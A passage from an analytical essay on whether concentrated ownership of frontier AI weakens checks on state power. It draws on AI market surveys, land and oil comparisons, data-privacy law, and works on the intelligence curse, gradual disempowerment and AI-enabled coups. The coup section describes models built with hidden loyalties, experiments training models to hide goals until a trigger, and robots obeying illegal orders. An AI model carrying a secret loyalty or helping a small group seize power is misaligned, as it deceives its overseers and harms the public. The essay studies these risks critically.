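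A survey for the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, produced a different ranking. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives of very large companies and put OpenAI first, with about 56 per cent of spending. Each survey could favour its sponsor's investment without being dishonest. The a16z survey, for example, left out start-ups that sell AI coding tools, and Anthropic is strongest in coding.

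Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports a third measure, based on payments by American businesses that use the expense-management company Ramp. In April 2026, 34.4 per cent of these businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI. The Decoder points out that this counts how many companies pay a provider and does not measure how much they spend.

Which firm leads matters less to the political argument than how small a share is left for the others. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, where a monopoly scores 10,000, Menlo's three shares alone give 2,770. OpenAI's 56 per cent in the rival survey would alone give 3,136. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The market for model access therefore looks highly concentrated whichever investor's survey is right, although the guidelines address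 competition and set no threshold for political danger.

### Open-weight models and models held back

Open-weight models are the main alternative to buying access. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's index. The gap is eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

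Government testers have studied the lag in hacking and computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks and matched one from the previous November on longer exercises. The lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten that the institute had measured for earlier models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, considered GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model in this field when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put a newer version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

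A few months' delay hardly matters to a tenants' association that wants to write letters and read housing law, but it could matter a great deal to a newspaper using a months-old model to defend its computers against attackers who have the newest one. Organisations also may not use the models available to them. Menlo found that open-weight models' share of business use fell from 19 to 11 per cent in 2025, and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of business customers at OpenAI or Anthropic to cheaper Chinese models.

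The published lag may also understate the real one, because companies do not release everything they have. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced an "AI co-mathematician" that Epoch lists as unreleased. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it said only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. This restriction has a good safety reason, since the same skill can repair a hospital's network or break into it. But the company then decides which organisations are trustworthy enough to have the best tools, and a government ministry is more likely to qualify than an opposition group.

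### Does it matter that the lead changes hands?

The leading companies compete hard, though Wang and colleagues call them an "emerging oligopoly". On Epoch's index, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. The margins were often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In September, GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored higher on software engineering.

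Customers can take advantage of this rivalry. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 81 per cent of large companies were using or testing models from at least three families. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* says that switching costs between coding models are very low, while Wang and colleagues think switching costs are rising. Both may be right, since a programmer can change tools in an afternoon, but a bank that has built and tested hundreds of procedures around one model cannot switch that quickly.

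This kind of competition protects a dissenter if one company dislikes her, because she can switch to another. As with Friedman's patrons, though, it helps her much less if all the companies follow the same official warning, even if the lead changes often.

The companies may not decide independently under pressure. All the leading developers in Epoch's table are American, so one government can threaten them all. They also rent computing capacity from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year, and it already rented from Google, a direct competitor. A contested oligopoly therefore counts as concentrated for the purpose of restraining the state, even if customers get low prices and rapid improvements.

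Market shares do not measure power directly. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By that definition, a company with 40 per cent of a market might have no power over its customers, because they would leave if it tried to make them do something. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose to measure power over AI more fully by combining its sources, the means by which an actor uses it, whom and what it covers, and how strong it is. They warn against treating power as a stock of resources, such as money. So far they have only a framework, and they want panels of researchers, companies, officials and civil society groups to choose the measurements. Until somebody does this, figures on chips and sales show who could have power over AI, but not how much they can do with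 it.

### A farm, a factory and a file

Even if frontier AI is as concentrated as land was in Harrington's England, it may not have the same political effects. Harrington's argument depended on land being immovable, feeding people, and remaining farmable when divided. The comparison below treats closed and open-weight models separately because they differ from each other almost as much as either differs from land.

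| | Farm | Factory | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner exclude others? | Yes, with fences and guards | Yes | Yes, one account at a time | No |
| Can others copy it without the owner losing it? | No | Only the designs | Yes, if they get the file | Yes |
| Can a state seize it? | Yes, in public | Yes, in public | Yes, perhaps secretly | Only individual copies |
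| Can a state compel its use without taking it? | Yes, with the farmer's labour | Yes, with the staff's help | Yes, with the staff's help | It can simply use a copy |
| Can thieves take it? | They can take crops, but not land | They can take machines and designs | Yes, by copying the file | There is nothing to steal |
| Is a small part useful alone? | Yes | Seldom | No | Everyone can have the whole |
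| Does it shape what people believe? | No | Only if it prints or broadcasts | Yes | Yes, but users can alter it |

A company that sells access to a closed model can exclude people more precisely than any landowner can. It can cut off a single customer immediately, without sending anyone to enforce the decision, and it may know what the customer was using the model for. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot stop anyone who has a copy from using the model.

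In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta could still use the model, but it had no way to get the copies back. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. The file is easy to copy, but running the model still requires expensive chips.

A parliament can split a 500-acre estate into ten 50-acre farms that each produce food, but a model's weights don't work if they are split up. A model can therefore become widely held only if many people have complete copies. Harrington's limit on estates took land from the rich to give it to others, whereas copying a model leaves the owner's copy intact and takes away only the income from being the sole seller.

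Seizing a model could also be less visible than seizing a steel mill. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his government to take over most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies knew at once, went to court, and won in the Supreme Court less than eight weeks later. A government could copy a model's weights without interrupting the company's business, and if it ordered the staff to keep quiet, customers might never find out.

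A seized copy loses its advantage quickly, however, whereas a seized field will still grow wheat in ten years. If open-weight models continue to lag by four months, by May they will roughly match a copy taken in January. A government that wants to stay at the frontier therefore needs the company's engineers to keep working, and has more to gain by compelling the company than by raiding it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets an American president require companies to accept and prioritise government contracts necessary for national defence.

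Software companies can resist compulsion, as Apple did in 2016. The FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case when someone else provided a way in. The government could not easily take what it needed from Apple's engineers, but their refusal stopped mattering once it found a substitute. The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic in 2026 tested a similar refusal.

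A government may also be able to get around a company's refusal to serve it by stealing the company's work. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computers while secretly working for Chinese firms. Those files were not model weights, but someone with access to weights could copy them in the same way. Landowners do not face this risk because land cannot be copied and taken abroad.

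The contrast with land is greatest for ordinary people, whose contribution to AI is mostly their data. A family with two acres can grow vegetables whatever its neighbours do, but one person's data is a tiny share of what an AI model is trained on. Someone who wrote a thousand words a day for 50 years would produce about 18 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. That person's writing would make up less than two millionths of the total, and Meta would not notice if it were withheld.

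People can bargain over data collectively, much like the associations Tocqueville described. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Those authors could rely on copyright law, whereas chatbot users have no similar property right in most of what they type and no union to press claims for them.

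A model also differs from a farm because it produces language, which can affect what people want and believe. OpenAI's products have around a billion users. Pitofsky worried about one family owning twenty newspapers, but every reader of a newspaper sees the same front page, so rivals can criticise its bias. A model answers each person separately, so a slight political slant would be hard for any user to detect, though researchers could find it by asking the same questions many times. If the weights are open, researchers can run those tests without the company's permission, and other developers can retrain the model to remove the slant.

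### How governments can buy what they may not take

American law on personal data shows how a state can gain power without confiscating anything. The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches, and officers usually need a judge's warrant to search a home. When the amendment took effect in 1791, most people who had private papers kept them at home or carried them. Today banks, telephone companies and software companies hold much of the equivalent information.

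In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey still obtained a suspect's records from two banks, and the banks did not tell him. The Supreme Court held that the cheques and deposit slips were the banks' business records and that he had no protected interest in them. Three years later it applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to someone else.

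The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's mobile-phone location records, containing 12,898 location points, without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that they had needed one. It reasoned that people who carry a phone cannot avoid leaving such a trail, which can reveal their political, religious and sexual associations.

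*Carpenter* concerned records that the government had compelled a company to hand over, and some agencies concluded that they could still buy similar information. Phone apps collect users' locations and pass them to data brokers, which combine data from different apps and sell it. A 1986 law restricts when telephone and internet companies can give customer records to the government without legal process, but it was not written with such brokers in mind. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought commercial location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for this.

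Such purchases can affect civil society directly. In November 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads had been sending location data to a broker that sold to military contractors. Advisers to the US intelligence agencies warned, in a report declassified in 2023, that commercial data could identify everyone who attended a protest. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

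The steel companies fought Truman because he had taken their property. In the data trade, the company that owns the records is paid for them, while the person at risk does not own them, usually does not hear about the sale, and has lost nothing she can point to in court. Harrington's farmer had a reason to defend his land because he was both its owner and the person who would go hungry without it. With personal data, the owner and the person at risk are different, so giving companies strong property rights in the data does little to protect the people it describes. Having more companies would not help much either, because an agency needs only one willing seller.

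AI companies hold unusually revealing records, since people use chatbots to draft strike plans, complaints about officials and letters to lawyers. These records have better legal protection than Miller's cheques. In 2010 a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails stored with a provider, and similar reasoning could cover conversations with a model. But a warrant requirement only limits access to what the company has kept, and customers may not control what it keeps. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computer once again holds its own records.

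### Chips, buildings and electricity

One objection to this comparison is that frontier AI still depends on physical property. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch can estimate who has how much compute because chips, buildings and power lines show up in sales figures and company accounts. Someone owns each of these assets, and a government or a landlord can cut off access to them.

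Export controls show that this kind of control can work, though imperfectly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own chips has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But some American chips have probably reached China illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

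The reply is correct about training new models and serving them to hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker for an existing model, because one organisation can run a copy on a few machines. A government that closed every large data centre in the country could still miss a copy running on a newspaper's own computers.

Physical property also does not restore Harrington's kind of independence. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble tenant farmers, since Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others own the most valuable equipment they use. Epoch AI notes that both are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute. For now, having several landlords gives them some protection, but a government that wanted to stop them could press the landlords instead. A large data centre is also easier to control than farmland, because a king who wanted the harvest had to send men to thousands of fields,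 while a government can send a few officials to one building or to its electricity supplier.

### What carries over from land to models

The argument about independent livelihood applies to AI in a weaker form. A company can cut off a translator or small newspaper that depends on its closed model, much as a landlord can evict a tenant farmer. For most work, though, the translator or newspaper could switch to an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. A newspaper without its own chips would have to rent them, but owners outside the largest five hold 29 per cent of the world's AI compute, which is more than enough for one newspaper. This protection would weaken if developers stopped publishing strong models, but it would not vanish at once, because nobody can recall the files people already have.

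Private support for dissent may even benefit from the shift from money to AI models. A patron who gives £10,000 to one campaign has that much less for the next, but a developer that publishes a model's weights helps every campaign at once, including those it would dislike. A single generous owner can therefore be enough. However, the supply of strong open-weight models now depends heavily on Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Their models can give an American critic some independence from Washington, but the Chinese government could press the companies to stop publishing them. As for money, AI mainly changes who has it to give, and a few founders and investors are a narrow group of patrons.

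Refusing to cooperate works best as a check on the state where a closed model is clearly ahead and the state needs the company's staff to keep it there. The check lasts only until the state can use a rival's model, an open-weight model or a stolen copy instead. A few months may be long enough to stop an illegal operation in an emergency, but not to outlast a government that can wait. The check largely fails where the state wants information about citizens, because the people with a reason to refuse do not hold the data.

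The state's dependence on revenue and labour is the hardest check to carry over from property to AI models. Landowners fed soldiers, and factory workers could stop production by going home, but a user who withdraws her data from an AI company does not stop its work. The state may still need the companies that train the models and those that own the data centres, and both can bargain with it. That bargain does not oblige them to seek anything for the people whose writing trained the models.

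## 2025 and 2026: whether AI frees rulers from needing their people

The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that the governed always outnumber their governors, who therefore "have nothing to support them but opinion". Hume wrote that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards like men. Harrington had made a similar point in reply to Hobbes, that a sword needs soldiers to hold it. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball quotes Hume and doubts that his observation will remain true. Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, expects that machines may soon do the work of soldiers and police officers. Governments might also draw revenue from data centres instead of from people's wages.

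If he is right, spreading property widely would not be enough to restrain the state. A country could have thousands of independent landowners, publishers and shopkeepers, and rulers who did not need their taxes or military service could still ignore them all. Three works from 2025 develop this argument but disagree about who would gain the power that ordinary people lost.

### Why a ruler pays for schools

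Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) begins with the reasons why powerful organisations treat ordinary people well. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. Drago and Laine point to Silicon Valley companies that did their programmers' laundry. Clean shirts hardly raised revenue, but a programmer with dirty ones might have left for a competitor. Their argument runs as follows:

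1. States and companies invest in people largely because people's work brings in taxes and profits.
2. AI that does almost every job better and more cheaply would end that return.
3. States and companies would then live on income from AI, as oil states live on oil.
4. People whose work nobody needs have little to bargain with.
5. Therefore states and companies will stop investing in people, who will lose their living and most of their political influence.

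One common reply is that some jobs will always need a human, since most parents would want a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine answer that parents' wishes don't matter if nobody has a reason to pay for the school.

Oil makes a ruler less dependent on taxes, but AI could make it unprofitable for him to invest in his subjects. Suppose, using invented figures, that educating a child costs the state $100,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state gets back $150,000, a profit of $50,000. A ruler who finds oil would still make that profit, so he would have no financial reason to close the school. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $200,000, the state gets back only $60,000 and loses $40,000 on every child.

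Oil-state rulers who neglect schools must therefore have another motive. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, suggest that such rulers see a more modern population as a political threat. Rulers of a country that drew its income from AI would still have that motive.

Drago and Laine propose testing their prediction by measuring the share of state revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and their suppliers. In 2022 all corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of revenue in the states of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the AI share approached oil's share in those countries, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse had begun. The measure is useful because anyone can check it against published budgets, but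 it could miss a government that still taxed wages after replacing its soldiers with AI.

### Losing influence without a villain

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), extend the argument from governments to economies and cultures. Their version needs no greedy ruler:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human workers, officials, buyers and voters.
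2. AI can replace this human participation a little at a time, and competition rewards whoever replaces it first.
3. As people take part less, these systems have less reason to respond to them, and people who lose influence over one system find it harder to correct the others.
4. Humanity could therefore lose its influence for good, even if no AI system rebels and no single breakthrough occurs.

If a bank's rivals let AI approve loans in seconds, the bank will lose customers by keeping human loan officers, even if its directors prefer them. The finance ministry then needs AI to supervise banks that work at that speed, and members of parliament need AI to understand the ministry's reports. Each decision is sensible for the person who makes it. But a voter who dislikes how banks treat her may then find no official who understands the system well enough to change it, even though nobody has seized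 power.

The argument depends most on its third premise. People already rely on systems that few of them understand, such as electricity grids, and can still vote out a government that fails to keep the power on. Kulveit and colleagues need to show that replacing people takes away their ability to correct such failures as well as their jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, questions a different assumption, that AI keeps advancing uninterrupted while people lose their influence. AI companies need customers, investors and electricity. If mass unemployment cut consumer spending or provoked riots, the money for the next generation of models might run out before people had become powerless.

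Carvalho makes this possibility central to his economic analysis. He examines an unlikely but catastrophic case in which machines replace people. He expects no boom in this case and argues that national income could shrink dramatically. In earlier economies, the owners of capital and their skilled staff and labourers needed each other. Once machines end this mutual dependence, the rich gain by undoing twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and have no incentive to support a basic income for people without work. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built the welfare state to prevent socialist revolutions.

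He also describes how people could make themselves easier to replace. Forecasters usually compare AI with a fixed human standard, but that standard could fall. A student who expects no work as a translator, for example, may never learn Japanese. If enough people give up on learning, AI can overtake them without improving. In this part of his argument, AI only has to be cheap enough to discourage people from training, even if it is no better than a well-trained person.

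Carvalho draws his main comparison with colonised peoples, but also mentions Japan's samurai as a milder precedent. For centuries, Japanese lords had paid the samurai hereditary stipends as warriors. The new Meiji government introduced conscription in 1873 and replaced the stipends with government bonds three years later. When samurai in the south-west rebelled in 1877, an army made up largely of conscripts defeated them. This history fits the theory closely, since the state stopped paying the samurai soon after it found a substitute, when they were too weak to prevent it. However, conscription passed military power to a larger part of the population, who could demand the vote in return for their service, whereas replacing soldiers with robots would create no such demand.

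### Coups that need few supporters

In March 1920 the German official Wolfgang Kapp and several thousand troops seized Berlin, and the elected government fled. Senior civil servants refused Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up within five days. The soldiers had obeyed the plotters, but a government also needs people to print notices, pay salaries and run trains.

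Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about what happens if a future Kapp can do without them. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The three authors argue:

1. Anyone who seizes or holds a state now needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers.
2. AI that surpasses the best human experts, together with robots, could do these people's jobs.
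3. A small group could make such systems obey it, or keep the most powerful ones for itself.
4. Therefore a small group, or even one person, could seize power without wide support, even in an established democracy.

Davidson and his co-authors see three dangers in the third premise. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which the robots should follow when the two conflict. Some of the robots would then carry out an illegal order that a human officer might refuse.

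A developer could also build systems that appear neutral but secretly serve one person. Testers might miss this, and because an institution may run thousands of copies of one model, one hidden loyalty could affect all of them. Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI projects are the most likely source of this danger. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models to hide a goal until a later signal. Those experiments show that hidden goals are possible in principle, but they do not show that someone could keep one hidden through years of military testing.

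The last danger is exclusive access. A company's chief executive or a government official could restrict the strongest systems to a few people, perhaps for good security reasons, and use those systems for political strategy, propaganda or hacking. They could do this even if the army had not adopted AI.

All of these dangers could arise while ordinary people are still economically useful. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed in their barracks, so plotters may need AI to replace only a small part of an army. But Davidson and colleagues, writing in April 2025, assume AI systems far more capable than those of the time, and assume that armies and governments would give these systems important tasks. They offer little evidence about when such systems will exist.

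### What oil has done to democracy

Drago and Laine's comparison with oil is the part of these arguments that researchers can test against history. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared how much each relied on oil exports with how democratic it was some years later, accounting for factors such as income and religion. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

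Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, which reduces public demand for a say in government. They can also pay for larger security forces. Finally, oil brings wealth without moving many people into the education and jobs that help them organise. AI income could produce the first two effects, and mass unemployment might produce something like the third.

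Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparing oil states with other countries confuses the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between them. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, and might have remained one without it. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed 168 countries over time, with data going back to 1800 for some. They tested whether a country became less democratic as its oil and mineral income grew, and compared its path with that of neighbours that had little such income. They found no lasting harm to democracy, and in many tests resources seemed to help it.

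Following each country through time deals with a weakness in Ross's study. But Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that a test covering two centuries can hide an effect that began late. Until the 1970s, foreign companies such as Exxon and BP kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross let the effect differ before and after that change, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980.

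Other researchers' results vary with the place and the method. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014), Anar Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies. On average, they linked oil with less democracy, but the link varied by region. The evidence therefore supports a moderate harmful effect in some circumstances, mostly that of keeping autocrats in power. It gives little reason to expect an established democracy to collapse when it becomes rich from a resource.

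If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, who receives the income matters as much as how large it is. Frontier AI companies now resemble the foreign oil companies before the 1970s, because most of the income goes to private firms and their suppliers. The comparison with oil would become more worrying if a government took over the AI companies or came to depend on taxes from them. This lends some support to Friedman's case for private ownership, although the old oil companies were not a reliable defence of democracy.

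Even among autocracies, rulers with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person per year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the danger of revolt. Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the south, and a ruler who fears his people has a reason to spend money on them even if he does not need their taxes.

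Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler's fear of revolt would protect people from a state with advanced AI. They argue that a sultan who builds hospitals out of fear can close them once the fear passes, and that surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. This is plausible, but it changes the argument, since they are now claiming that AI would remove the threat of revolt as well as the need for taxes. The oil states cannot serve as evidence for that claim, because rebels there could still frighten a ruler.

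### Why Norway escaped

Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and puts the state's oil income into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised the finance ministry, attributes the success to the country already having a stable democracy since independence in 1905, honest officials, working courts and a press that kept watch on the government. A study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which Drago and Laine cite, similarly found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

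This is good news for the countries where most frontier AI firms and their customers are, since many of them had elections and courts long before they had AI. Drago and Laine are less hopeful. They note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row, and that building institutions as good as Norway's takes a long time.

Norway's government also never stopped needing its people. About 70 per cent of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on Norwegians' wages and purchases, and Norwegians serve as its police officers, soldiers and judges. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that its people did not earn, but no country has yet tested whether democracy can survive when the state hardly needs its people's work.

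### If AI does only some of the work

All three arguments are strongest if machines can do nearly everything. Many economists expect AI to do less than that. In *Power and Progress* (2023), which Carvalho discusses, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson thought AI was more likely to lower many people's wages further than to create a future without work. On that view, the state would keep most of its taxpayers but have less income to tax.

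Partial automation could even give some workers more power. If running a power station takes ten essential tasks and AI can do nine of them, the people who do the tenth can still shut it down. General strikes rely on this ability to stop essential work. A government that automated 90 per cent of its work would therefore reduce its dependence on workers by less than 90 per cent.

A few people are easier to buy or watch than many. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler spends $10 billion a year on the loyalty of the people he needs. Divided among a million soldiers, that is $10,000 each. If machines let him rely on 10,000 technicians instead, he can give each of them $1 million, and his secret police have 99 per cent fewer people to follow. The technicians could bring him down by refusing to work, but the pay and surveillance give them strong reasons not to. He would be in the position of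 Hume's sultan, who did not need his subjects' good opinion as long as he kept that of his guards.

Partial automation would also divide the population. A state that needed engineers but not drivers would have a reason to pay for universities, but less reason to pay for schools in a town where most people drove lorries. The engineers' bargaining power would help the drivers only if the engineers chose to use it for them, as skilled workers sometimes did when they joined general unions. The claim that many people could lose their influence is therefore much more secure than the claim that everyone will.

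An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, adds that soldiers can refuse an order and officials can carry it out slowly, while AI agents could be far more loyal. Slow compliance matters because it is much safer for officials than open refusal. A tax inspector who repeatedly loses the file on an opposition newspaper may never have to explain herself, but if software did the same, someone would assume it was broken and repair it.

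### Votes, courts and pensioners

Retired people pay little tax on wages and will not fight in a war, yet politicians in rich democracies are careful not to upset them. OECD countries spend roughly 8 per cent of national income on public pensions. Democracies also pay for the care of people who have never been able to work. Both groups have votes and legal rights that do not depend on being economically useful, and an entire population out of work would still have its votes.

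This is the best objection to the intelligence curse, because it challenges the step from losing economic value to losing political influence. Drago and Laine partly accept it. They name the vote as one source of people's bargaining power and think a democracy can break the curse if its institutions keep control of the new income. Elections were still putting pressure on AI policy in November 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin judges that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the backlash against the governing party in that month's American congressional elections.

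Defenders of the three arguments can reply that pensioners are safe partly because other people are still useful. Workers support pensions because they expect to grow old, and clerks, judges and police officers carry out the laws that protect those who cannot protect themselves. Judges cannot enforce their own rulings, so they would need other people to act if a president with a loyal army of machines ignored an order to hold an election.

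Qureshi, writing for 80,000 Hours, reports Hadshar's concern that even if elections go ahead, a small group with very capable AI could come to matter more than whoever wins. Checks and balances developed over centuries at the speed of human work. A court may take two years to hear a challenge to a new benefits system, and by then an AI-run ministry could have replaced the system ten times. But courts and parliaments could use AI to keep up, and governments could still pass laws that slow their own ministries down. Hadshar's argument therefore gives a reason to update democratic checks but doesn't show that they must fail.

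Rulers may have first extended the vote because they needed soldiers and feared revolution, but most citizens and officials in a democracy now regard it as a right, and a politician who tried to take it away would meet resistance even from people with no material stake in it. Such customs protect people considerably, but they work best while the state still needs enough people that their resistance would harm it.

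### What competition between firms can and cannot do

So far, the case for dispersal has rested on the assumption that dissenters gain when more people hold power. This remains true for coups. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher if one project leads the world by a wide margin. Several rivals with similar models could examine one another's systems for hidden loyalties, and any one supplier would find it harder to control an army that bought from all of them. But rivalry does not remove the danger, because a president might get one company to cooperate, or use AI systems the government already had.

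Competition gives much less protection against the intelligence curse. A hundred rival AI companies would still replace workers, and the state could fund itself by taxing all of them. They would probably replace workers faster than a monopolist, because each would fear falling behind. Countries compete too, and Drago and Laine expect that a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay everyone a basic income might lose ground to countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues describe competition as one of the forces that remove people from their own institutions.

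Carvalho's framework makes the same distinction. Its account of corporate power depends on how hard it is for newcomers to catch up with the leading models. He imagines governments exempting AI companies from ordinary rules to beat a foreign rival. The companies then absorb energy and transport firms and become partners of the security services. They could then cut off a whole country from their models, much as a national rail strike stops a country's trains. Cheap, strong open-weight models would weaken that threat, but they would not restore the mutual dependence between rich and poor or make learning a skill seem worthwhile to a student.

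Dispersing ownership of AI among companies therefore solves only part of the problem. If AI greatly reduces the value of labour, the number of companies that own AI will matter less than the number of people who own a share of what it produces. A rule that kept ten AI companies in business would create ten owners comparable to great landlords. Harrington might have recognised this problem, since his republic limited the size of estates so that thousands of families could live from their own land.

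### A 23 per cent chance

On 26 November 2026, a writer using the name nonplus estimated in *Paths to extreme power concentration* that there is about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. nonplus considers two routes the likeliest: an autocratic country pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or a democracy's elected leader teams up with one of the top AI companies. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent. This figure is lower mainly because such a person has to get past a government that can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

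The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and developers a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment if it does, would put this part of the risk at about 9 per cent. With chances of 50 and 30 per cent, it would be about 3.5 per cent. Neither figure includes the chance that a few people take control with weaker AI, or that AI escapes everyone's control.

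The threshold of 25 people also excludes much of what the other writers fear. Carvalho's scenario, in which a thousand rich families ignore everyone else, would not count, and neither would the society Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nobody is in charge. The number is an estimate of extreme takeovers, so it is little help in judging slower losses of democratic control.

nonplus describes the figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges for them. Breaking a question into smaller ones can expose inconsistent beliefs, but it does not turn guesses into measurements. Suppose that a route requires three steps, to which a forecaster gives chances of 50, 40 and 30 per cent. Multiplied together, they give the route a 6 per cent chance. If each guess were ten points higher the answer would be 12 per cent, and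 if each were ten points lower it would be 2.4 per cent. Few people can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is 30 or 40 per cent, yet a few such differences change the result fivefold.

The routes could also overlap, because the same history may fit more than one of them even though only one group can end up in control of the future. A chief executive might begin a takeover alone and bring in the president halfway through, or a president might begin it and later lose control to the company. Adding up the company-led routes, as nonplus does, is correct only if each history is counted once. If 2 percentage points of a total of 23 had been counted twice, the true figure would be 21. That error would be small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

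Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises precise-looking probabilities of AI catastrophe in general and urges readers to examine the actual routes to disaster and the assumptions behind the mathematics. nonplus does part of this by listing routes, giving each a probability and ending with the questions that would most change the estimates. The estimates have had little independent scrutiny, though. The post also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, which published the report on coups, and 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled concentration of power, so agreement within the field is weak confirmation.

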